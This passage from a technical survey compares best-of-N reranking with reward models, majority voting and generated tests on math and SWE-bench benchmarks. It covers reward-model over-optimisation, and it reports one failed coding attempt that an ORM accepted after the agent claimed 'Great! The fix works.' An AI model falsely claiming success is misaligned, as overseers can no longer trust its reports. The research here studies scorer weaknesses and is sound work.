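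Variation in f has the opposite effect, so a scorer's mistakes lower accuracy less when they are concentrated on a few problems. Suppose f averages 0.1 because the scorer accepts every wrong answer on a tenth of the problems and none on the rest. With p = 0.2 and t = 0.9 everywhere, the limit is 0.92. A dataset's average values of p, t and f therefore don't determine its limit, which is lowest when the scorer accepts the most wrong answers on the problems the generator solves least often.

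The best number of candidates also depends on p. For the scorer that ranks 1% of wrong answers above every correct one, accuracy peaks at 7 candidates when p = 0.5 and at 69 when p = 0.01. In a dataset split equally between these two kinds of problem, average accuracy peaks at about 25 candidates. At that point, adding candidates lowers accuracy on the easy problems but still raises it on the hard ones.

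Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the plateau for programs. They considered a system that keeps sampling until a program passes HumanEval's tests, and checked the passing programs against HumanEval+'s much larger test set. They left out tasks where the original tests failed a program that passed the additional ones, so the original tests accept every correct program (t = 1) but also some wrong ones. With an unlimited budget, accuracy on a task equals the share of passing programs that are correct.

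The limit rose almost linearly with the generator's single-sample accuracy. Several models could not have matched the accuracy of a single GPT-4o answer, however many programs they wrote. Stroebl and colleagues suspect that weaker models understand the tasks less well and so write fragile programs that happen to pass the tests. But the plateau formula predicts part of the pattern without this explanation, because even if the tests catch the same share of every model's wrong programs, a larger share of the passing programs is wrong when p is lower.

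Their figures for Llama 3.1 8B show how much variation in p across tasks matters. They class 58% of the tasks as easy, which the model solves 87% of the time, and 42% as hard, which it solves 13% of the time. The tests accept a quarter of its wrong programs. As more candidates are added, accuracy therefore approaches 96% on easy tasks and 37% on hard ones, or 72% overall. Using the average p of 0.56 for every task would give a limit of 84%.

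Stroebl and colleagues also asked when to stop sampling if returning a wrong program carries a penalty. In the two-group model with the Llama figures, each new attempt on a still unsolved task has the following chances.

| Attempt | Task is hard | Correct program passes | Wrong program passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 56% | 11% |
| 2 | 83% | 26% | 19% |
| 3 | 97% | 15% | 21% |

Easy tasks soon get a program that passes, so later attempts go mostly to hard tasks, where a passing program is more likely to be wrong. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the system should stop after two attempts, even if computation is free. In experiments with four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models, the best number of attempts was at most five when the harm from a wrong program was four times the benefit of a correct one, and zero when the harm was large enough.

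This decline is in net value, not accuracy. More attempts can only add to the number of tasks solved, because a task without a passing program counts as zero. An ordinary best-of-N system always returns an answer, so it cannot give up on a task to avoid the cost.

The study has other limits. People wrote the tests, but a deployed system might use tests written by a language model, which can also reject correct programs. The false positives were unevenly spread across tasks. On 70 of 150 HumanEval+ tasks, fewer than 90% of the passing programs were correct, and these tasks accounted for most of the difference between strong and weak models.

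### Over-optimising a reward model

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) scores answers on a continuous scale instead of marking them right or wrong. Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so the team used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. This "gold" model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the team trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those comparisons. They then chose the answer with the highest proxy score from N candidates and tracked its gold score as N increased.

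The gain in gold score over an average answer, R, closely followed the formula

R = d(α − βd), where d² = ln N − (N − 1)/N

d² is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far selection shifts the returned answers from what the generator normally writes. d grows slowly with the number of candidates, from 1.4 at N = 16 to 2.4 at N = 1,000 and 3.2 at N = 60,000. The constants α and β depend on the proxy, and R peaks at d = α/(2β). With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, R peaks at 1.00 with about 147 candidates, then falls to 0.95 at 1,000 and 0.66 at 60,000.

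Gao and colleagues chose the formula using pools of up to 1,000 candidates and found that it still fitted pools of up to 60,000. This is consistent with the impossibility result of Dorner and colleagues, which is only that small pools can't be used to predict results in large ones for every possible scorer. Real reward models may behave more regularly than the worst case. Larger proxies and more training data both led to higher gold scores, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger generator gained less from selection, but its gold score peaked at almost the same d.

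The formula can't be applied directly to accuracy because the loss it predicts eventually grows without limit, while accuracy can't fall below zero. The results also measure agreement with another reward model, not with people or an answer key.

Gao and colleagues also show that simple noise can't explain the decline. Suppose the proxy's score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. The expected true quality then rises with the proxy's score. If the noise and the quality have the same variance, an answer that scores two points above average has an expected quality one point above average. A decline requires a different kind of error, such as the proxy consistently giving very high scores to a type of bad answer.

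In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how the peak depends on the amount of training data. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion and pools of up to 8,192 candidates. The highest gain in gold score grew roughly in line with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. Raising M from 600 to 300,000, the range they tested, increases √(ln M) only from 2.5 to 3.6.

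The theory implies that the useful KL divergence grows with ln M, where M is the amount of training data. For large pools of N candidates, the divergence is about ln N − 1, so the useful number of candidates grows as some power of M. A developer with little training data should therefore draw fewer candidates.

The exact form of the curve is less certain. For the smallest proxy, ln M fitted almost as well as √(ln M) (R² of 0.990 and 0.992, respectively), and it fitted slightly better when the comparisons were noisy. The team also increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest training set covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the variety of prompts rather than the number of comparisons. The theory also assumes that answer quality is normally distributed, which is impossible when answers are only right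 or wrong.

### Following the scores less closely

If the top-scored answers are unreliable, the system can rely on the scores less. Unlike vote-based rules, soft best-of-N does this without needing matching answers. It picks candidate i, with score rᵢ, at random with probability

e^(λrᵢ) / (e^(λr₁) + … + e^(λr_N))

When λ = 0, this is a random choice from the pool. As λ increases, it approaches ordinary best-of-N.

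Soft best-of-N helps most when the scorer rates its mistakes only a little above the correct answers. For example, the earlier scorer that puts 1% of wrong answers on top might give those answers a score of 1, correct answers 0.9 and all other wrong answers 0. In a very large pool, ordinary best-of-N is then almost always wrong. Soft best-of-N with λ = 5 is right 90% of the time, because each top-scored mistake is only somewhat more likely to be chosen than each correct answer, and correct answers are 25 times as common. If correct answers scored 0.5 instead, accuracy would be 55%, and no other value of λ would do much better.

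Selecting with λ = 5 is less accurate than ordinary best-of-N when the scorer is good. If the scorer made no mistakes and still gave correct answers a score of 0.9, λ = 5 would be right 96% of the time in a very large pool, while ordinary best-of-N would reach 100%.

Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens*, prove that for scores between 0 and 1, the KL divergence of soft best-of-N is at most

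ln(N / (1 + (N − 1)e^(−λ)))

This never exceeds λ, however large the pool, whereas the divergence of ordinary best-of-N keeps growing with ln N. The expression inside the logarithm also limits how much more likely selection can make any particular answer. With λ = 3, selection can make an answer at most about 20 times as likely, so mistakes that make up 0.8% of the generator's answers can make up at most about 16% of the returned ones. The same limit applies to correct answers, so if 0.1% of the generator's answers are correct, at most about 2% of the returned answers will be.

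Aminian and colleagues conclude from theory and experiments that softening reduces over-optimisation, especially when the reward model is poor. Their analysis assumes that, for each prompt, the true rewards and the reward model's scores for the generator's answers have both been rescaled to spread evenly between 0 and 1. Correctness has only two values and can't be spread this way, so their bounds on the loss in true reward don't carry over directly to accuracy. The developer also has to choose λ, and the best value depends on how unreliable the top scores are.

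### A scorer that ranks perfectly

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that no scorer can do better in best-of-N than one that ranks every pair of answers to a problem correctly. Such a scorer always ranks the best answer in the pool first, so another scorer can at most equal it. When answers are either right or wrong, reranked accuracy equals oracle accuracy at every N if, on each problem, every correct answer outscores every wrong one. This holds for any generator and any value of p, even if p varies between problems.

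The theorem doesn't extend to scorers that are nearly perfect. The scorer that gives its highest scores to some wrong answers still ranks the correct answer higher in 99% of pairs with one correct and one wrong answer, but its accuracy with 400 candidates is 4%.

A perfect ranking also doesn't guarantee good results in reinforcement learning. Razin and colleagues took their true reward and moved the scores closer together without changing their order. A language model trained with these scores improved more slowly than with less accurate reward models, the best of which ranked only 66% of pairs of the model's own answers correctly. Training relies on differences between scores, so small differences give the model only a weak signal. Ordinary best-of-N would choose the same answers with the compressed scores as with the original ones, but soft best-of-N with the same λ would choose more randomly.

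## Measured results in mathematics

On grade-school problems, early ORMs chose correct answers much more often than majority voting did. When reasoning models generate the answers, majority voting usually does better than the ORM. Few of the studies that show this change report all four accuracies (single-sample, majority, reranked and oracle). They most often omit the oracle accuracy, which is needed to calculate what share of the possible gain reranking recovers.

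### Grade-school problems

Cobbe and colleagues had an ORM rank 100 solutions to each GSM8K test problem. When the generator and the ORM each had 6 billion parameters, the top-ranked solution was correct slightly more often than a single answer from a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model. Reranking improved accuracy about as much as making the generator 30 times larger. When both models had 175 billion parameters, reranking solved 55.0% of the problems, according to Uesato and colleagues' list of earlier results. Cobbe and colleagues show the smaller generator's oracle accuracy only as a curve.

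Performance peaked at about 400 candidates with the smaller models, and the team attributed the decline beyond that to wrong solutions that the ORM scored highly. They used 100 candidates in most experiments because that gave most of the benefit with a quarter of the compute.

Uesato and colleagues fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K's worked solutions and sampled 96 solutions to each test problem. Majority voting was correct on 77.7% of the problems, and voting weighted by an outcome reward model's scores was correct on 85.2%. Their main results do not include single-sample or oracle accuracy.

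The ORM removed between 29% and 34% of voting's errors with all four versions of the generator that they tested:

| Version of the generator | Error, majority vote | Error, ORM |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted with five worked examples | 41.5% | 27.8% |
| Prompted, then reinforcement learning on final answers | 23.5% | 16.6% |
| Fine-tuned on worked solutions | 22.3% | 14.8% |
| Fine-tuned, then reinforcement learning on final answers | 20.2% | 14.2% |

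The ORM's advantage shrank from 13.7 to 6.0 percentage points as the generator improved. Its reduction in reasoning errors persisted after reinforcement learning. Among solutions with correct final answers, replacing voting with the ORM cut the reasoning-error rate from 12.1% to 3.7% for the fine-tuned generator, but only from 19.8% to 12.4% for the prompted one.

With the fine-tuned generator, a PRM raised accuracy to 85.9%, 0.7 points above the ORM, or about nine more problems out of 1,319. The team started the PRM from the ORM's weights, then trained it on 1,560 solutions that people had checked step by step. The ORM had learned from roughly 680,000 automatically labeled solutions. The comparison therefore shows what a small number of step labels adds to an existing ORM, but it doesn't fully test one kind of training against the other.

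### Competition problems and step labels

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues found a clearer advantage for PRMs in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). They used a stronger generator, many more step labels and the harder MATH dataset. All their large models came from GPT-4 before it had any training on human preferences. To get more training problems, they moved 4,500 of MATH's 5,000 test problems into the training set. The remaining 500 became the test set now called MATH-500.

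With 1,860 candidates per problem, majority voting solved 69.6% of problems, selecting with the outcome reward model (ORM) solved 72.4%, and selecting with the process reward model (PRM) solved 78.2%. Selecting with the ORM solved 14 more problems than voting, and selecting with the PRM solved 29 more than with the ORM. The PRM's advantage grew with the number of candidates. Weighting a vote by the PRM's scores made no noticeable difference. The comparison doesn't include single-sample or oracle accuracy.

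The PRM estimates the probability that each step is correct, and the product of these probabilities is the solution's score. Human annotators labeled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to train it. The ORM was trained on about 16 times as many solutions, 100 for each of 12,000 problems, with labels from the answer key. The two sets also differed in content because the annotators saw mainly wrong solutions that an earlier PRM had rated highly. Labels on such convincing mistakes are more useful for training.

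To separate the effect of the labels from these differences, Lightman and colleagues trained much smaller models, with about 200 times less pretraining computation, and used the large PRM in place of human annotators. They trained three kinds of small reward model on identical solutions:

- a PRM, with step labels from the large PRM
- an ORM, with one label per solution from the large PRM
- an ORM, with one label per solution from the answer key

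The small PRM did best at choosing among 500 candidates at every training set size. The ORM trained on labels from the large PRM did noticeably better than the one trained on labels from the answer key. The large PRM can reject a solution that reaches the right answer by faulty reasoning, so false positives in the labels account for part of an ordinary ORM's disadvantage. The rest comes from not being told where the first mistake is. In a related experiment, labeling convincing wrong solutions instead of random ones made step labels about 2.6 times as data-efficient.

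The large models also chose among 100 answers to each of 234 questions from recent American exams, namely the Advanced Placement (AP) exams in calculus, chemistry and physics, and the AMC mathematics competitions.

| Exam | Questions | Majority | ORM | PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 86.7% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 71.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 82.2% | 77.8% | 86.7% |
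| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 32.8% | 49.1% | 53.2% |
| All | 234 | 61.3% | 63.8% | 72.9% |

The ORM's overall lead over voting comes entirely from the AMC problems, where the most common answer was usually wrong. On the three AP exams together, voting was right about 77% of the time and the ORM about 72%.

Outcome labels can still help a model that already learns from step labels. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports accuracy on MATH-500 averaged over six generators and pools of 8 to 128 candidates. Single answers were correct 64.4% of the time. A process model called CRM raised this to 72.1%, and adding outcome labels to its training raised it to 73.4%. The paper's own method reached 74.4%.

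### Coverage grows faster than selection improves

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, drew up to 10,000 answers per problem from Llama 3 models on GSM8K and MATH. Oracle accuracy rose above 95%. Majority voting and reward models stopped improving after a few hundred answers, so the later samples improved oracle accuracy almost exclusively.

With newer generators, too, the gap between majority voting and oracle selection widens as candidates are added. Giannone, Eyceoz and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability*, tested Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small model that writes about 6,000 tokens of working per problem. They used five problem sets from 2024 to 2026, drawn from AIME and HMMT, the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament. On average, a single answer was correct 42.1% of the time.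 Between 8 and 64 candidates, oracle accuracy rose from 62.6% to 74.7%, while majority voting rose only from 49.0% to 50.9%. Voting therefore achieved 34% of the possible gain over a single answer with 8 candidates, and 27% with 64.

On HMMT 2025, voting accuracy fell slightly, from 32.1% to 30.8%, as the number of candidates increased, while oracle accuracy rose from 46.5% to 60.7%. If a generator's most common answer to a problem is wrong, adding candidates makes voting more likely to select that answer.

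### Many scorers on one pool

*AgentV-RL* (Zhang, Fu et al., 2026) compared more than a dozen scorers on the same candidate answers. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct generated 128 answers to each problem at temperature 1.0, and each scorer chose among 32, 64 or all 128. The test sets were MATH-500, GSM8K, AIME 2024 and Gaokao2023, which takes its problems from China's university entrance exam.

The study doesn't report majority or oracle accuracy for these pools. The single-answer figures in the first row of the table are inferred from the changes reported in a second experiment, where the generator revised one answer from each pool. These figures are noisy because they rest on one answer per problem. The table shows results for a selection of the scorers, in percent.

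| Scorer | MATH-500, N = 32 | N = 64 | N = 128 | GSM8K, N = 128 | Gaokao2023, N = 128 | AIME 2024, N = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (single answer) | 47.0 | 47.0 | 47.0 | 80.6 | 37.1 | 13.3 |
| GRM-Gemma-2B (ORM) | 45.6 | 48.8 | 46.6 | 73.4 | 33.2 | 30.0 |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-8B (ORM) | 54.4 | 55.2 | 53.8 | 87.6 | 39.7 | 36.7 |
| InternLM2-20B (ORM) | 54.0 | 52.2 | 53.6 | 89.8 | 43.9 | 40.0 |
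| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B (ORM) | 54.6 | 56.4 | 55.4 | 91.5 | 44.4 | 40.0 |
| EurusPRM-Stage2 (PRM) | 36.0 | 31.8 | 31.0 | 57.5 | 25.7 | 23.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B (PRM) | 65.2 | 69.4 | 70.2 | 95.4 | 54.3 | 46.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained as a verifier | 70.0 | 72.6 | 72.4 | 92.2 | 51.9 | 36.7 |
| Agentic verifier, 4B | 73.8 | 76.2 | 79.0 | 93.3 | 57.4 | 53.3 |

On MATH-500, increasing the number of candidates from 32 to 128 changed the accuracy of each of the five ORMs in the study by at most one point. Some scorers did worse than picking an answer at random. On GSM8K, a random answer was correct about 81% of the time, but the answer that EurusPRM-Stage2 chose from 128 candidates was correct only 57.5% of the time.

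The best PRM beat the best ORM on every test set, but this is weak evidence about the value of step labels in general. Zhang and colleagues describe their ORMs as models that score overall quality from preference data, while the best PRM was built for mathematics. An ORM trained on correctness labels for maths problems might have done much better. The two EurusPRM models performed worst on MATH-500, so learning to score steps doesn't guarantee a good result.

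The agentic verifier is a language model that checks a solution over several turns and can run short Python programs. It checks each solution twice, once from the problem forward to the answer and once from the answer back to the problem. Each check ends in a verdict of true or false, and the score is the average probability of "true". Zhang and colleagues first trained it on 15,000 worked checks that had reached the right verdict. They then used reinforcement learning on another 50,000 examples, rewarding verdicts that matched the correctness label. An ordinary ORM learns from the same kind of label, so the verifier's advantage cannot come from human step labels.

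Much of the agentic verifier's advantage comes from reasoning before scoring. Qwen3-4B without the extra training already beat the 70-billion-parameter INF-ORM by 17 points on MATH-500 with 128 candidates. The full method added 6.6 points, and removing the Python tool reduced that gain by only 1.6 points. Zhang and colleagues report a lead of 25.2 points over the best ORM, but they measure it from Skywork's 53.8%. INF-ORM scored 55.4%, so the lead over the best ORM is 23.6 points. On GSM8K, the best PRM beat the agentic verifier at every pool size.

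The verifier uses about 8,300 tokens to check one candidate, or over a million for a pool of 128, which makes the result less attractive. With that much checking, the system solved 53.3% of AIME 2024. Giannone and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a later model of the same size and family as the verifier, solved 56.5% with a single answer. When the verifier is much better at mathematics than the generator, it may take less compute to have the verifier's model solve the problem.

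The pool also shows how much generators have improved. Cobbe and colleagues extrapolated that a fine-tuned model would need 10^16 parameters to solve 80% of GSM8K with one answer per problem, but Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reaches that score with about 7 billion parameters.

### Reasoning models as generators

Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Majority is not always right*, tested Qwen3 reasoning models, which can write a long working-out before the solution (thinking mode) or skip it. They drew 128 answers to each problem in AIME 2024 and 2025 and HMMT 2024 and 2025, then split them into 16 pools of eight. Two mathematics ORMs, the AceMath reward models with 7 and 72 billion parameters, scored the answers and selected the highest-scoring one in each pool. The study reports all four accuracies.

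The table shows averages over the four competitions, in percent.

| Generator | Single | Majority | ORM, 7B | ORM, 72B | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, non-thinking | 7.9 | 12.4 | 14.5 | 16.0 | 21.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, thinking | 33.0 | 42.4 | 37.6 | 37.1 | 54.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking | 57.8 | 65.3 | 57.8 | 58.6 | 74.1 |

In non-thinking mode, the larger ORM recovered 58% of the possible gain and voting recovered 32%. In thinking mode, the same ORM recovered 19% with the smaller generator, where voting recovered 43%, and 5% with the larger generator, where voting recovered 46%. When each ORM and each competition are counted separately, the ORM beat voting in seven of eight comparisons in non-thinking mode and in one of 16 in thinking mode. With the strongest generator, the 7-billion-parameter ORM was no better on average than choosing at random.

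Zhao and colleagues suggest that learned scorers help more when the generator is weak or noisy. Their experiment can't distinguish this explanation from a mismatch between the scorers' training data and the answers they scored. The AceMath models date from 2024, before Qwen3, so they were not trained on its answers. Solutions written after long reasoning may differ from those in their training data.

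Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) ran a better-matched test in *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*. Their generator was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a reasoning model. They used a pairwise loss to train a 1.5-billion-parameter ORM on answers from ten reasoning models, including the generator's family. The training set had 11,420 problems with ten answers each. The ORM read only the final written solution, not the reasoning before it.

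With 32 candidates, the ORM still trailed voting on all three mathematics sets:

| Test set | Single | Majority | ORM, top score | ORM, weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 67.0% | 83.4% | 79.1% | 85.6% |
| AIME 2025 | 51.9% | 66.6% | 60.8% | 68.8% |
| LiveBench Math | 62.1% | 67.0% | 64.1% | 67.5% |

The study plots oracle accuracy but doesn't give the numbers. A mismatch in training data is a weaker explanation here, although the ORM was much smaller than its generator. Accuracy from choosing the top-scored answer also stopped improving early and then declined as the pool grew. The team saw similar results with generators of 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

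Giannone and colleagues found that whether majority voting beat choosing the top-scored answer depended on the competition. They used Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B to give each answer one overall score, based on its last 2,048 tokens. With 32 candidates, majority voting did better on AIME 2025 (60.8% against 51.7%) and AIME 2026 (65.8% against 59.2%). On HMMT 2025, the top-scored answer was correct 36.7% of the time. Majority voting was correct 30.8% of the time, hardly more than the 30.3% for a random choice.

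Voting may be weak on HMMT partly because answers count as equal only if their text is identical. AIME answers are all integers, but HMMT answers can be expressions with several correct forms. In Zhao and colleagues' tests on HMMT 2025, voting beat a single answer with all three generators, by up to ten points.

In two other studies, trained scorers matched or beat voting. In *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Qwen3-32B in thinking mode solved 24 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems with one answer and 26 with a majority vote of 16. Choosing answers with a trained judge that rated each one separately also gave 26. On AIME 2025, the figures were 22, 24 and 25. The judge's results include some voting, because the system takes a vote when several answers tie for the top rating.

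*TrajSelector* (2025) describes a scorer that uses the generator's internal representations. With 32 candidates from Qwen3-8B, the scorer was on average 4.6 points more accurate than voting. It beat other methods based on process reward models by 4.3 to 12.2 points, so the best of those was about level with voting and the worst was almost eight points behind it.

*TrajSelector* also shows how noisy such results can be. Averaged over six competitions, a random choice was correct 43.6% of the time from five answers and 46.4% from ten. These rates should differ only by chance, so gaps of two or three points in the same table are weak evidence of a real difference. With ten candidates, voting scored 46.1%, slightly less than a single answer at 46.6%, while the oracle scored 62.3%.

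Montgomery and colleagues reduced this kind of noise by averaging over 1,000 random pools per problem, which gave 95% confidence intervals of about ±0.5 points. But those intervals do not measure how much the results would change with different problems. An AIME set has only 30 problems, so each one is worth 3.3 points.

### When voting is hard to beat

The table gives the main results in percent. A dash means the number is not among the study's main results. For Zhao and colleagues, the results are averages over the four competitions, and the scorer is the larger AceMath model. For comparison, the table includes the results Chow and colleagues got before they retrained their generator.

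| Study | Generator | Test set, N | Scorer | Single | Majority | Reranked | Oracle | Share recovered, vote | Share recovered, scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cobbe and colleagues | GPT-3 175B | GSM8K, 100 | ORM | – | – | 55.0 | – | – | – |
| Uesato and colleagues | 70B, fine-tuned | GSM8K, 96 | ORM, weighted vote | – | 77.7 | 85.2 | – | – | – |
| Uesato and colleagues | 70B, fine-tuned | GSM8K, 96 | PRM, weighted vote | – | 77.7 | 85.9 | – | – | – |
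| Lightman and colleagues | GPT-4 base | MATH-500, 1,860 | ORM | – | 69.6 | 72.4 | – | – | – |
| Lightman and colleagues | GPT-4 base | MATH-500, 1,860 | PRM | – | 69.6 | 78.2 | – | – | – |
| Chow and colleagues | Gemma 2B | MATH, 32 | Reward model | 22.0 | – | 26.8 | 60.0 | – | 13 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | MATH-500, 128 | INF-ORM, 70B | 47.0 | – | 55.4 | – | – | – |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | MATH-500, 128 | Agentic verifier | 47.0 | – | 79.0 | – | – | – |
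| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B, non-thinking | AIME and HMMT, 8 | ORM | 7.9 | 12.4 | 16.0 | 21.9 | 32 | 58 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B, thinking | AIME and HMMT, 8 | ORM | 33.0 | 42.4 | 37.1 | 54.7 | 43 | 19 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, thinking | AIME and HMMT, 8 | ORM | 57.8 | 65.3 | 58.6 | 74.1 | 46 | 5 |
| Montgomery and colleagues | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | AIME 2024, 32 | ORM | 67.0 | 83.4 | 79.1 | – | – | – |
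| Montgomery and colleagues | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | AIME 2025, 32 | ORM | 51.9 | 66.6 | 60.8 | – | – | – |
| Giannone and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | AIME 2025, 32 | PRM, one score per answer | 45.3 | 60.8 | 51.7 | 75.8 | 51 | 21 |
| Giannone and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | AIME 2026, 32 | PRM, one score per answer | 50.0 | 65.8 | 59.2 | 83.3 | 47 | 28 |
| Giannone and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | HMMT 2025, 32 | PRM, one score per answer | 30.3 | 30.8 | 36.7 | 56.7 | 2 | 24 |

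When the generator is strong, voting is hard to beat even for a fairly good scorer. In Zhao and colleagues' pools from Qwen3-8B, the vote was right about 65% of the time, and only about 9% of pools contained a correct answer that the vote missed. An ORM that found the correct answer in half of those missed pools would still do worse than voting if it overturned more than 7% of the vote's correct choices. In the pools from Qwen3-1.7B without thinking, the vote was right about 12% of the time and missed a correct answer in another 9%. An ORM that also found half of the missed answers there could overturn up to 38% of the vote's correct choices and still match voting.

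The older exam results also fit this pattern. Lightman and colleagues' ORM beat voting on the AMC problems, where voting was right a third of the time, and lost to it on the AP exams, where voting was right about three-quarters of the time. But voting's accuracy alone does not determine which method wins, since Uesato and colleagues' ORM beat voting on GSM8K even though voting was right 77.7% of the time. Their ORM was as large as the generator, was trained on the generator's own answers, and was used to weight the votes. None of the studies with reasoning models tested an ORM with all three advantages.

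Even with a weak generator, choosing the answer a reward model scores highest can be less accurate than majority voting. Rakhsha and colleagues found this on MATH-500 in five of six pairings of older generators with general preference models.

Weighting a vote by the scores often beats both plain voting and the top-score rule. Montgomery and colleagues' weighted vote beat plain voting by 0.5 to 2.2 points on the three mathematics sets. They also tested a rule that averages the scores for each final answer and subtracts a larger penalty from answers with fewer votes. It did about as well, reaching 69.1% on AIME 2025. In Giannone and colleagues' tests, weighting the vote by the PRM's scores matched plain voting on AIME 2025 and raised accuracy from 65.8% to 68.3% on AIME 2026. On HMMT 2025, it matched the top-score rule at 36.7%.

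Weighting votes can also reduce accuracy. In Zhao and colleagues' tests of Qwen3-8B on HMMT 2025, a plain vote was right 56.4% of the time. Weighting the votes by the smaller AceMath model's scores lowered this to 36.1%, below the 46.0% for a single answer. Negative scores could explain both this drop and the weighted vote's drop on CommonsenseQA.

Montgomery and colleagues achieved their improvement with little extra computation. Generating 32 candidate answers for an AIME 2025 problem took 1,434 seconds on one processor, and scoring them took 1.7 seconds. Scoring increased the number of arithmetic operations by 2%.

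## Measured results in programming and software engineering

In programming, the main alternative to an ORM is to run each candidate program on a few test inputs and check the results. Majority voting matters less than in mathematics because correct programs seldom have the same text.

These experiments use tests in two ways. Hidden tests determine which candidates count as correct, and therefore the single-sample, reranked and oracle accuracies, although a faulty program sometimes passes them. Other tests can help choose a candidate before the hidden tests grade it. These may be examples from the problem statement, a software project's existing tests, or new tests that a language model writes for the task.

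Many of the results come from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked bugs from real software projects. An agent, here a language model that can run commands and edit files, investigates each bug over many steps and submits a patch. The ORM usually reads the whole record of the attempt, including the reasoning, commands, command output and patch.

### Learned scores on real software faults

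Selecting among 16 attempts with Pan and colleagues' ORM solved 32.0% of these tasks, against 42.8% for oracle selection. The ORM thus recovered about half of the possible gain over a first attempt at temperature 0. With eight attempts, the figures were 29.8% and 37.8%, so doubling the number of attempts added 2.2 points to reranked accuracy and 5.0 points to oracle accuracy.

Pan and colleagues also tested agents that follow a more fixed sequence of steps, on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite. With eight attempts per task, a 7-billion-parameter ORM raised the accuracy of an agent of the same size from 10.0% to 13.3%, and a 32-billion-parameter ORM raised that of a 32-billion-parameter agent from 19.7% to 26.3%. Accuracy was still rising at eight attempts with the larger ORM, but it stopped rising after four with the smaller one, even when the smaller ORM ranked the larger agent's work.

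The 29.8% on SWE-bench Verified came from an ORM trained with LoRA, a method that adjusts a small number of added weights and leaves the original model unchanged. Training all the weights gave 27.2%. Pan and colleagues suggest that LoRA's restriction may guard against overfitting.

*R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) compared an ORM with tests on the same attempts. The agent solved 34.4% of SWE-bench Verified with one attempt, and an oracle choosing among 26 attempts would have solved 64.4%. Selecting with the ORM solved 42.8% and selecting with tests solved 43.7%, which recovered 28% and 31% of the 30-point gap between one attempt and the oracle. Both levelled off at about these figures as the number of attempts grew. Combining the two methods solved 51.0%, recovering 55% of the gap. The pool contained one attempt at temperature 0 and 25 at 0.8 or 0.9, so the single-attempt baseline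 may differ from the pool average here too.

### How learned scores and tests fail

The combination worked so much better because the two kinds of score are wrong in different ways. Jain and colleagues trained a second agent to look at the project's existing tests and then write ten new ones for each bug. They kept only the patches that did best on the existing tests, then scored each by how many of the new tests it passed.

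The main weakness of this score is that correct and wrong patches can tie. For most tasks, fewer than a fifth of the new tests gave different results for the top-ranked correct patches and the top-ranked wrong ones. Many tests did not reproduce the fault, so they passed even on the unrepaired code. Others had bugs and failed the correct patch. On a small but significant share of tasks, up to 10% of the tests passed a wrong patch and failed a correct one.

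An ORM gives a continuous score, so it seldom produces ties, but it can score a failed attempt highly because the agent sounded confident. Jain and colleagues examined one failed attempt that their ORM wrongly accepted. One of the passages the ORM gave the most weight began with the agent's remark "Great! The fix works."

Jain and colleagues also trained ORMs on only part of the agent's record. Selecting with an ORM that read the full record solved 42.8% of tasks, compared with 37.6% for one that read only the patch. Leaving out only the agent's thoughts lowered the result by 1.4 points, or seven tasks, to 41.4%. They conclude that the ORM relies heavily on superficial clues. However, the record also contains real evidence, such as the output of tests the agent ran, and reading the full record improved selection overall.

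The combined method first makes a shortlist of the patches with the highest ORM scores. It then runs the existing tests and removes patches that break working features. Each remaining patch receives one point for every new test it passes, plus its ORM score, which lies between 0 and 1. One extra passed test therefore outweighs almost any difference in ORM score, so the ORM score mainly determines the shortlist and breaks ties.

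Adding only the existing tests to the ORM raised accuracy from 42.9% to 47.4%, and adding the new tests raised it to 51.0%. Without the shortlist, accuracy was 49.8%. Jain and colleagues think the shortlist helps by keeping misleading tests away from weak patches.

Writing more tests was a better use of computation than making more attempts. Increasing the number of attempts from 16 to 21 raised accuracy from 47.6% to 48.4%. Keeping 16 attempts and running the test-writing agent five more times raised it to 49.3%, and those runs usually take much less computation.

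### An ORM for long attempts

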